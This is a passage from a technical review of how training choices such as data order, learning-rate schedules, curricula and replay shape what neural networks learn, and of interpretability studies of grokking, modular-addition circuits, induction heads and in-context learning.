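The comparison also doesn't isolate the optimiser. The evolved network grew from simpler ones while people selected images without a fixed target, whereas SGD trained a fixed structure towards one finished image. The networks could differ because of the update rule, the growing structure, the changing goals or the sequence of earlier images. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SGD might produce less fractured networks in a different setup, and that evolution towards a single fixed target may produce the same disorder.

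They also expect some critics to question whether the disorder matters. They reply that it could make large models worse at applying a principle where training examples are scarce, at producing new ideas and at learning later tasks. For instance, if a model used separate methods for arithmetic in physics and in calculus, improving one would not improve the other. This concern is plausible, but the evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image. A language model handles many tasks with the same weights, which may make training more likely to produce methods that those tasks share.

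## Do data order and learning-rate schedules leave lasting differences?

The order of training examples and the learning-rate schedule together determine how much each example affects the final weights. Changing either could make a network learn faster, improve its final score or alter what it learns. Further training could then erase or preserve the difference.

### How much each example counts

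Suppose a model has one weight, w, and each example pulls it towards a target c through the loss ½(w − c)². A step with learning rate η moves the weight to (1 − η)·w + η·c, so the example contributes in proportion to the learning rate at that step. Every later step then shrinks this contribution. In a run of T steps, the target from step t makes up a share of the final weight equal to

η_t · (1 − η_(t+1)) · (1 − η_(t+2)) · … · (1 − η_T).

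With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the last example has a share of 10%, and the example 31 steps earlier has 0.4%. If the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.1 to almost zero over 100 steps, the last example has a share of 0.1%, and the example 31 steps earlier has the largest share, 1.9%. Lowering the learning rate preserves more of what the model has recently learned, because later steps overwrite less of it, but the very last examples barely change the weights.

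Language models show the same pattern. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on their own training batches, in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or with one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfitted the last batches. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested whether such measurements show where to put the best data. The researchers trained several models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. Loss on held-out text was lowest when that data went in the part of the run where the finished model had the lowest loss on the training batches. With a schedule that lowers the learning rate in sudden steps, the best position could be well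 before the end of training. For AdamW, it depends on the learning rate, weight decay and batch size together, because they determine how quickly new updates replace old ones.

### Warm-up, cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay

Most language-model training starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. This keeps the early steps small. Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on a single batch. The loss may also curve too sharply near the initial weights for large steps.

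In a cosine schedule, the learning rate then falls along a smooth curve. If η₀ is the peak, T the number of steps and α the final learning rate as a fraction of the peak, the learning rate at step t is

η(t) = η₀ · [(1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/2 · cos(πt/T)].

With α = 0.1, the learning rate is 55% of its peak halfway through training and 12% when a tenth of the run remains. The formula includes T, so developers have to choose the length of the run in advance.

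Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) avoids this by holding the learning rate at its peak for most of the run, then lowering it quickly, often over the last tenth. Developers can continue the constant phase for as long as they like and start a decay whenever they want a finished model. But in one comparison in *Straight to Zero*, a straight-line decay over the whole run gave a final loss about 0.84% lower than the best WSD run.

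### The river valley

Under WSD, the loss stays high during the constant phase and then drops sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The river slopes gently downhill, unlike the level valley floor described earlier, and lasting progress comes from following it. Batch noise again makes the weights bounce between the walls, which adds to the loss. A larger learning rate speeds up progress along the river but also makes the bouncing worse.

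Suppose the loss at the river starts at 3. At a high learning rate, it falls by 0.0001 per step along the river, while the bouncing adds 0.1. At a tenth of that learning rate, both numbers are ten times smaller. After 500 steps the losses are 3.05 and 3.005, so the slower run looks better. But cutting the faster run's learning rate to a tenth soon lowers its loss to about 2.96, because the bouncing shrinks and the run has already moved farther along the river.

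To test this picture, Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate. They measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite walls of a valley. When they lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from one checkpoint to the other. This fits the picture well, although one line between two checkpoints covers little of a space with 124 million dimensions.

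The two phases may also teach a model different things. Some tokens are nearly certain from the context, such as the next word of a well-known fact, while others have many reasonable continuations. When a token is uncertain, different examples pull the prediction towards different answers, so the model needs small steps to settle on the right probabilities. Wen and colleagues studied this with an invented language in which each city has its own mix of residents' names. At the best solution, the total curvature of the loss for a city equals 1 minus the sum of its squared name probabilities. If 95% of residents share one name and the rest share another, the curvature is about 0.1. With ten equally common names, it is 0.9. The steep walls therefore come from the cities where names are uncertain, while the predictable cities form the river.

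When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language, lowering the learning rate helped more for cities with more varied names, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. Compared with a constant learning rate, it reduced the overall loss but slightly raised the average loss on the predictable cities. The schedule therefore changed which facts the model learned best, although nothing suggests that the model stored them by a different method.

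Another experiment tested whether the effect of a schedule survives further training. Two models with 0.6 billion weights, one trained with a cosine schedule and the other with WSD-S, a variant of WSD, reached similar losses after 50 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens, once with each schedule. The model that had started with WSD-S ended with a lower loss both times. The researchers suspect that spending too long at a low learning rate makes a model a worse starting point, but they do not identify what changes inside it.

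The timing of learning-rate decay can affect a model's final loss. In one small model, starting the decay just after a temporary spike in the loss raised the final loss by about 0.02.

### Easy examples first

In 2009, Bengio and colleagues proposed training networks on easy examples before hard ones, which they called curriculum learning. In one experiment, a network learned regular shapes such as squares and circles before more varied ones. In another, a language model started with text made up of common words, and rarer words were gradually added. They argued that a curriculum could speed up training and lead to better solutions.

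Later work gave more support to the claim about speed. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared image classifiers trained on easy examples first, on hard examples first and in random order. With the usual data and training time, no order had a statistically significant benefit. Training on easy examples first helped when training time was short or some labels were wrong. Mislabelled examples usually look difficult, so this order probably delays them until the network has learned the main patterns.

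Language models see most of their text only once, which is closer to the case with limited training time. *QuRating* (2024) sorted 30 billion tokens by how much expertise the text required. Training from low to high expertise raised average performance on test tasks by 0.6% compared with shuffled data. The reverse order raised it by 0.5%, which suggests that starting with easy text isn't the whole explanation. Only the low-to-high order improved predictions of held-out text.

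Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found larger gains in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained language models with 0.5 billion weights on the same 10 billion tokens in different orders, at a fixed learning rate. When they sorted the text by the variety of its vocabulary, the best average score on eight benchmarks was 1.8% higher than with shuffled data, and the model reached it in 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by length gave about the same score as shuffling in 27.5% fewer steps. For most measures of difficulty, the advantage shrank towards the end of the run, so the gain was mainly in speed.

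A curriculum also changes which examples the model has seen by any given step. To separate this from the effect of order, Zhang and colleagues took the data a model had seen before its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than the original shuffled baseline but worse than the one trained in order, so both the selection of examples and their order had helped.

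The advantage in score could also last through further ordinary training. After the curriculum, the researchers trained all the models on the same additional 10 billion tokens of shuffled text. Models that had started with the vocabulary curriculum finished 2.6% above the baseline if they continued from their last checkpoint, and 3.5% above it if they continued from their best one. The second figure may be too high because the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its benchmark scores. In a longer test with 100 billion tokens, an advantage of about 3.1% remained. Because the learning rate was fixed, these results are hard to apply to runs that end with a learning-rate decay.

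### Different orders, same phases

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. They compared shuffled text with text ordered by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. For a model with a billion weights, they tested only shuffled text and text ordered by verb variety.

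They described each checkpoint of the smallest models by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their overall size, and used a statistical model to divide training into five phases. The models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the data order, but spent different amounts of time in each. This is evidence against the idea that a curriculum sends training down an entirely different route. However, such coarse statistics could easily miss a difference in the circuits the models learned.

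Data order affected some skills. The verb order improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the model with 410 million weights. The word-frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average. Late in training, the smaller models trained on shuffled text began to worsen as their output layers came to rely on a few directions. The sorted orders largely prevented this in models with up to 160 million weights, but the difference almost disappeared at 410 million.

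None of the three orders simply ran from easy to hard. Low-scoring text, which came first, often included computer code and specialised vocabulary, and the highest-scoring text included repetitive lists of words. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, web pages and scientific abstracts, so the differences in grammar could come from that timing as much as from difficulty.

### How decay can cancel a curriculum

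Developers may also order text by quality, with the best material last, so that the model will forget less of it. But most learning-rate schedules use the smallest steps at the end, when the model trains on that material.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, using models with 1.5 billion weights trained on 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, ordering the text from worst to best gave a much lower loss on held-out text than shuffling did. Most of this advantage disappeared under WSD and cosine schedules. It also shrank as the decay got longer or the final learning rate got lower. The held-out text was high quality, so some of the advantage at a constant learning rate may have come from ending training on similar text.

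One solution is to replace the decay with an average of the last few checkpoints. In the river valley, the average of checkpoints on opposite walls lies near the river, so averaging removes much of the bouncing without shrinking the steps. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Schedule | Shuffled | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

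Combining ordered data with averaging gave the best score, but it was only 0.39 points above shuffled data with WSD. Ordering also helped slightly on these benchmarks under the cosine schedule, which was unexpected given the results on held-out text. Luo and colleagues got a larger gain, 1.64 points over shuffled data with a standard decay, by combining ordered data, averaging and a milder decay. The best final learning rate for ordered data was about a third of the peak, compared with nearly zero for shuffled data. *Puro-2B* (2026) used a similar recipe to train a small language model, ordering the text within each source, continuing late training at a constant learning rate and averaging six checkpoints.

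The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives further evidence that schedule and data interact. With the same data, three schedules produced almost the same final loss and similar benchmark scores. When the researchers increased the share of carefully selected text in the last tenth of training, the score rose under WSD but fell slightly under the cosine schedule. The WSD result is compatible with the finding that decay wastes good data, because the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, compared with about one three-hundredth in the main tests by Luo and colleagues, so the late text could still have a substantial effect.

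### Replaying old data

Developers often finish training on a smaller set of specialised text, such as mathematics, and may mix in general text to stop the model from forgetting what it already knows. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that this can also improve performance on the specialised text. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million distinct tokens of specialised text. With the right amount of general text mixed in during fine-tuning, the models did as well as if there had been up to 1.87 times as much specialised text.

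Replay also helped when the researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion weights. It improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%. But in the small models, replay stopped helping if three quarters of the specialised text had appeared earlier in training. The learning-rate schedule mattered much more than replay. For mathematics, lowering the learning rate over the last tenth of training instead of over the whole run had the same effect as using 28 times as much specialised text.

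*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the benefit of replay, which mixes earlier training data with new data, can depend on the learning-rate schedule. The researchers took a model with 630 million weights that had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens that included mathematics. Every run used the same amount of mathematics, so mixing it with web text meant introducing it earlier. Mixing led to a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this period, but at a constant learning rate it was better to leave all the mathematics until the end and use it alone. The same reversal occurred in a larger model with a different architecture.

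Step size is part of the explanation. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If the mathematics comes last and alone, the learning rate averages 5% of its peak while the model trains on it. If web text makes up half of each batch, the mathematics is spread over the last 20% of the run, where the learning rate averages 10% of its peak. Kotha and Liang used so little specialised text that, even repeated several times, it would have fallen within the final decay, so larger steps may explain some of the benefit they found.

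Final loss was lowest when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics first appeared and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of comparisons, the best decay covered between 10% and 40% of the period that included specialised text. This did better than a constant learning rate or a decay that began as soon as the specialised text appeared. The experiments do not establish whether these differences would survive further training.

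### Memory for recent examples

Order can also affect which passages a model remembers. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models, published the exact order of the training data, so researchers can check when a model saw each passage. In their first paper, in 2023, however, they concluded that order made little difference, because memorised passages seemed to be spread evenly through training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model could continue it word for word.

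However, testing for exact repetition can miss weaker memorisation. If recent training raises the probability of the right word from 5% to 10%, but another word has a probability of 50%, the model still gives the wrong continuation. In 2024, Lesci and colleagues used a more sensitive method, comparing how much the loss fell on a batch after the model trained on it with how much it fell on batches the model had not yet seen. If the loss fell by 0.4 on the trained batch and by 0.2 on the unseen ones, training on that batch accounted for a drop of 0.2. By this measure, how strongly Pythia models memorised a batch did depend on its place in the training order and on the learning rate. Larger models memorised batches more strongly and for longer.

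*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) uses this effect to test whether one model was derived from another. If developers shuffle their training data, an unrelated model should have no tendency to assign higher probability to text from late in that particular order, but a model derived from theirs may. This tendency usually remained detectable in the fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo that the researchers tested, so a trace of the original order can survive further training on other data.

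Data order affects attempts to identify which examples caused a particular behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that later data have more influence, so the answer depends on whether the question is about the actual training run or the average over many reshuffled runs. An example could matter a great deal in one run only because it came near the end. They also cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models are.

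Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that the order of training could be detected in a model's internal activity. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about invented names, one set after another, then averaged the model's internal activity for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell early names from late ones using this activity with about 90% accuracy, even for names the classifier had not seen before.

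The six sets were otherwise similar, so the classifier could not rely on an obvious difference in subject. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the result either. The earlier sets left a recognisable trace in what the model learned, even after training on the later ones. The classifier could read the order from the model's activity, but this does not mean that the model uses that information. The experiment also used separate blocks of data, unlike a single pass through shuffled text.

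### Which patterns come first

The learning rate can also affect which of several useful patterns a network learns first. In 2019, Li, Wei and Ma added small patches to CIFAR-10 images as clues to the class. Networks that started with a small learning rate learned to use the patches almost immediately. Networks that started with a large one learned more from the rest of the image, and didn't use the patches until the learning rate dropped. At the end of training, the networks that started with a small learning rate were less accurate on images without patches.

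This resembles the experiment in which networks trained with Muon began using a bright pixel earlier than networks trained with SGD, except that here the schedule differed and the optimiser stayed the same. The effect of the early phase lasted through the later training at a low learning rate, so the schedule changed more than the speed of learning. As in the pixel experiment, the networks computed different functions but may not have learned different algorithms.

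Li, Wei and Ma attributed the result to the noise that comes with large steps, which can prevent a network from fitting patterns that need precise weights. The large learning rate delayed the network's learning of the patches, even though they were reliable clues. A large learning rate therefore does not always make a network learn the most predictable pattern first, although the invented language of cities and names might suggest that it does.

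In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that training with a high learning rate can lead to sparser features, meaning that fewer distinct units are active for each input. The effect was stronger when the learning rate stayed high for longer before dropping. This is a lasting change in how the network represents its inputs. It could mean that the network has learned a simpler algorithm, but the network might also be doing the same computation with fewer units.

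### What remains after fine-tuning

The learning-rate schedule that gives the best pretrained model may not give the best model after fine-tuning. In *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either decaying the learning rate after warm-up or keeping it constant. The models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning, even though decay can improve performance before fine-tuning.

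Yano and colleagues found that learning-rate decay led the models into sharper minima, and they suggest that models in flatter minima are easier to adapt. Similarly, in the river-valley picture, a model that has not yet settled at the bottom can still move quickly along the river. But flatness is an uncertain explanation, for the reasons given earlier, and the schedules also differ in how much the model can learn from the last part of its data.

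Averaging checkpoints may give the benefit of a decay without this drawback. *WSM* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) kept the learning rate constant and merged checkpoints at the end. With high-quality text in the final phase, this improved on WSD by 3.5% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and by 5.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. An advantage remained after fine-tuning, so a schedule can still affect performance after further training.

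## How much the learned algorithm varies between runs and during a run

Most of the comparisons so far inferred a network's algorithm from its behaviour or from general features such as rank. For modular addition, such as adding hours on a clock face, researchers have traced the computation inside small networks step by step, so they can check more directly whether two training runs, or two moments in one run, use the same algorithm.

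### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned to add the numbers as angles on a circle, the method described earlier for a clock face.

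A 12-hour clock shows the steps for 9 + 5. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It then combines them with two standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is the position at 60°, or 2 o'clock. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The correct answer (2) scores 1, its neighbours (1 and 3) score 0.87, and the answer on the opposite side (8) scores −1.

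The correct answer's lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be only 0.0015. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies, using a circle with different spacing between consecutive numbers for each. If a second clock moves 150° per hour, 1 and 3 score −0.87 on it. Adding the two clocks' scores gives a total of 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The trained network used five frequencies.

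Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Keeping only the parts the algorithm needs lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

### How one run changes its method

The network fitted its training pairs early but got most new pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is another case of grokking. To see what happened before the jump, Nanda and colleagues computed two measures based on the five frequencies throughout the run.

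The first measure is the training loss after removing those frequencies from the outputs. Removing them barely changes the loss while the network relies on memorised answers, but raises it once the network relies on rotation. The second measure is the loss when only those frequencies remain, which falls as the rotation method improves. Together, the two measures divide the run into three phases.

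| Phase | Passes through the data | Change inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | It fits the training pairs without the five frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on rotation | Still high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | It loses the memorised answers | Falls suddenly |

The learned algorithm therefore changed while training accuracy stayed perfect, and well before the test results changed. In the second phase the network contained both methods, and the remaining memorisation still caused errors on new pairs. However, the two measures could not have predicted the jump, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

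Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, drove the change in this experiment. The networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, and a weaker penalty delayed the jump. Varma and colleagues explained this in 2023 as a competition between circuits. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, while a general circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes this account in its review of the field.

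Suppose memorising adds one unit to the training penalty per example, while the general circuit adds 1,000 units in total. With 3,000 examples, the general circuit has the lower penalty. If training then continues on only 500 of them, memorising has the lower penalty, and the network should lose its general method. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they called ungrokking, and then confirmed it. They also predicted and found "semi-grokking", in which a network generalises late and only partly when the number of training examples is near the point where the two penalties are equal.

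The conditions for grokking vary. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the losses on training and test pairs fell together, without a delay. Thilak and colleagues reported grokking without an explicit penalty in 2022, and Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the size of the starting weights could cause or prevent it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites several examples in networks other than transformers, although some researchers had suspected that grokking was peculiar to transformers. Grokking shows that a network can switch algorithms during a run, but the cause of the switch may differ from case to case.

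### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks would learn the same method. They called the rotation method the clock and described a second method, the pizza, which averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and the midpoint between their positions is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies on the line through 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock. The midpoints for 3 and 11 and for 12 and 2, which also add up to 2, lie on the same line. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and these lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza. The network can get the answer by computing which line the midpoint is on.

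The pizza method fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, so the method cannot distinguish the two sums, although their answers are 2 and 8. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. That distance is 1 for two equal numbers, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for opposite numbers. If a network uses the pizza, its confidence in the right answer should depend on how far apart the inputs are.

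Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a transformer whose attention gave both inputs a fixed weight. When they isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. One circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%, because different circles fail on different input pairs. The full network used more circles and made no errors. A transformer with ordinary attention showed the clock's pattern instead.

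The researchers attribute the difference to the operations each method needs. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU units can produce. To test this, they blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched abruptly from the pizza to the clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. All of them had perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the switch.

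The clock and pizza methods did not cover every run. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others had arrangements such as lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Some networks also seemed to combine the two methods.

### One algorithm after all?

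McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disputed that these were different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they described both as versions of one general method based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

This theorem lets us split one large remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, to find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, we can divide 14 by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 2 each time. The hours that leave a remainder of 2 are 2, 5, 8 and 11 when dividing by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 when dividing by 4, so the answer is 2, the only hour in both lists.

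A prime number such as 59 can't be split in this way, but a network can do something similar. Each frequency singles out a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one answer with a high score. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly above the others grows with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which the sums wrap around. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed this pattern, whether the networks had clock-style attention, pizza-style attention or no attention. When the modulus was 66, which can be split exactly, networks favoured the frequencies that split it.

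McCracken and colleagues also found that most first-layer units followed a single wave for each input, across many different network settings. Nanda and colleagues had modelled these units with more complicated formulas that multiplied waves together. The number of frequencies did depend on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs used every possible frequency. Adding either a learned representation or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues could not explain why.

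Their claim is about an abstract template whose steps can each be carried out in different ways. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. On this reading, the result does not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who compared those lower-level steps.

In a sequel, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouping the first-layer units by frequency. If the clock network used the clock algorithm, the pairs of inputs should have formed a ring at this stage. In both networks they filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks of both types, whose units responded most strongly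 when the two inputs were almost equal.

Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same kind of solution, because flattening the torus gives the disc. In the disc networks, the strength of the response depends on the distance between the inputs, while in the torus networks it hardly does. Their definition of sameness is broad, since Zhong and colleagues used this kind of difference to tell algorithms apart.

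The evidence therefore supports a shared general plan, in which networks represent numbers as waves and combine several frequencies, but not the idea that every network performs the same steps. The original clock network may also have been closer to the pizza algorithm than its outputs suggested, so researchers who compare two networks by their behaviour can overestimate how much their methods differ.

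### The same data, different rules

Modular addition has one right answer for every pair, but in language tasks several rules can fit most training examples and still disagree about unusual ones. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT that differed only in random seed, which determined the order of the fine-tuning data and the starting weights of the final layer.

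One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only checks whether the words match would predict that it does. The models did similarly well on ordinary test examples but differed greatly on examples designed to expose this shortcut.

Using the straight-line test for basins, Juneja and colleagues found two clusters of models. Models in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order. Those in the larger one took account of sentence structure but tended to wrongly assume that a sentence implies any clause inside it. Such a model might conclude from "If the judge resigned, the lawyer won" that the judge resigned. A model's cluster predicted which shortcut it used much better than its sharpness, which was a poor predictor.

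*Interpretability Creationism*, an essay by one of the researchers, describes how the team used checkpoints to test whether the word-matching models were just slower to learn. In a related task, recognising duplicate questions, some models near the edge of the weaker cluster later moved towards the better one. But models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, so at least some of the differences were not just due to slower learning.

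These results are good evidence that random seeds can lead to different rules, even when every run starts from the same pretrained model. They do not show which circuits implement those rules. Li and colleagues came closer to identifying such circuits in 2025, when they trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task that several rules could solve. Models whose attention followed a hierarchical pattern on ordinary inputs were more likely to apply a hierarchical rule to out-of-distribution inputs. However, disabling the pattern showed that it could predict a model's rule even when the model did not rely on it. An internal feature can therefore indicate which rule a model learned without being part of the algorithm.

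The training data also affect how much learned algorithms can differ in this way. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the complexity of the training sentences determined whether models learned hierarchical grammar or surface shortcuts.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

The random seed can also determine whether a model learns an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not.

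Averaging scores across runs hides this split. If 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, although no run scores near that. The share of successful runs can rise gradually as models get larger, while someone who trains only one model at each size sees a sudden jump between failure and success.

The two groups first appeared abruptly, when the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. No one-layer model, however wide, extended the method to longer numbers, although all of them could add numbers of the lengths they had trained on. The architecture therefore determined whether a run could find the more general solution, and chance influenced which runs did. The split also appeared in a continuous measure based on the loss, so it did not come only from scoring each sum as right or wrong.

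Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

| Model and share of multiple-choice data | Results across seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, 5% | Most score close to zero |
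| 0.5 billion weights, 10% | One group scores close to zero, another at least 25% |
| 0.5 billion weights, over 20% | All score around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion weights, 10% | All score around 25% or higher |

Random guessing gives 25%, so the runs near zero had failed to give answers in the required format. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning a format than about reasoning. It also changed only part of a pretrained model at the start, so fully independent runs might vary more. Still, the results suggest that the amount of variation can change with scale. Runs differed most near the point where a model became able to learn the ability, and they became more alike with a larger model or more relevant data.

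### A circuit that forms in many models

Induction heads are the best-known example of a circuit that appears repeatedly in language models. If an article mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later says "Marta", an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalski", even if the name never appeared in training.

This version of the circuit needs two attention heads in different layers, because the later head uses the earlier one's output. The earlier head labels each token with the token before it, so "Kowalski" is labeled as coming after "Marta". When the model reaches the second "Marta", the later head attends to the token with that label and copies "Kowalski" into the prediction. A real name may take several tokens, in which case the circuit repeats the process.

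This is a form of in-context learning, using information in the input to make better predictions without changing the weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training. In small models, the loss curve had a bump at the same time, and the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers found supporting evidence in models with up to 13 billion weights, though they could trace the circuit in less detail.

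In modular addition, the general circuit grew gradually before it improved test accuracy. Induction heads seemed to form and affect predictions at about the same time. A sudden improvement can therefore follow either a sudden change inside the network or a long period of hidden progress.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

A circuit that forms early may not remain in use. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained small transformers to label a new item that followed some labelled examples. The model could either copy the label of the matching example or ignore the examples and recall the right label from training.

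Giving the examples new labels distinguishes these strategies, because only a model that reads the context, rather than relying on memory, will use the new labels. The models first learned to use the context, then gradually stopped as training continued, while their training loss kept falling. A longer run could therefore produce a model that was better at its training task but had lost the more flexible ability to use the context.

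In the grokking experiment, a penalty on large weights helped remove memorisation. Singh and colleagues found that a similar penalty could help in-context learning last longer. But general methods do not always replace memorised ones, and which lasts may depend on the task and on how much of the network's resources each needs.

In 2025, the same group found that the final strategy was a hybrid. The models remembered which label belonged to each item, but they used that memory only if the label also appeared in the context. This strategy competed with in-context learning, but the two shared parts of their circuits. In this task, in-context learning could not develop quickly unless the strategy that later replaced it was also developing, more slowly. The researchers also found a version of the task in which in-context learning lasted.

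One algorithm can therefore help build another and then be replaced by it. The circuits also overlap, which makes it harder to divide a run into clean stages. Both studies used small models and artificial data, so they do not show that large language models lose in-context learning when trained for longer.

In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt found evidence of a related change in language models. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Given the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", function-vector heads would represent something like "give the opposite". Copying an earlier word would not be enough to complete a new pair.

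Yin and Steinhardt found that, across 12 language models, disabling function-vector heads impaired learning from a few examples more than disabling induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning the simpler induction mechanism may make the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn, but tracking the heads during training does not prove this. Their results also weaken the earlier case that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured, because predicting later words in a long text and working out a task from examples may require different circuits.

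### What stays the same when the parts change

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues looked for stable circuits in language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. One task they gave the models was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where the answer is "Anna". A model can solve this by detecting which name appears twice, ruling it out and copying the other.

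The models acquired these abilities, and the types of component behind them, after similar amounts of training. Individual attention heads could later stop doing a job while other heads took it over, but the overall method stayed the same. Models of different sizes used similar methods. A description such as "find the repeated name and copy the other one" could therefore remain accurate throughout most of training, even when the heads involved changed.

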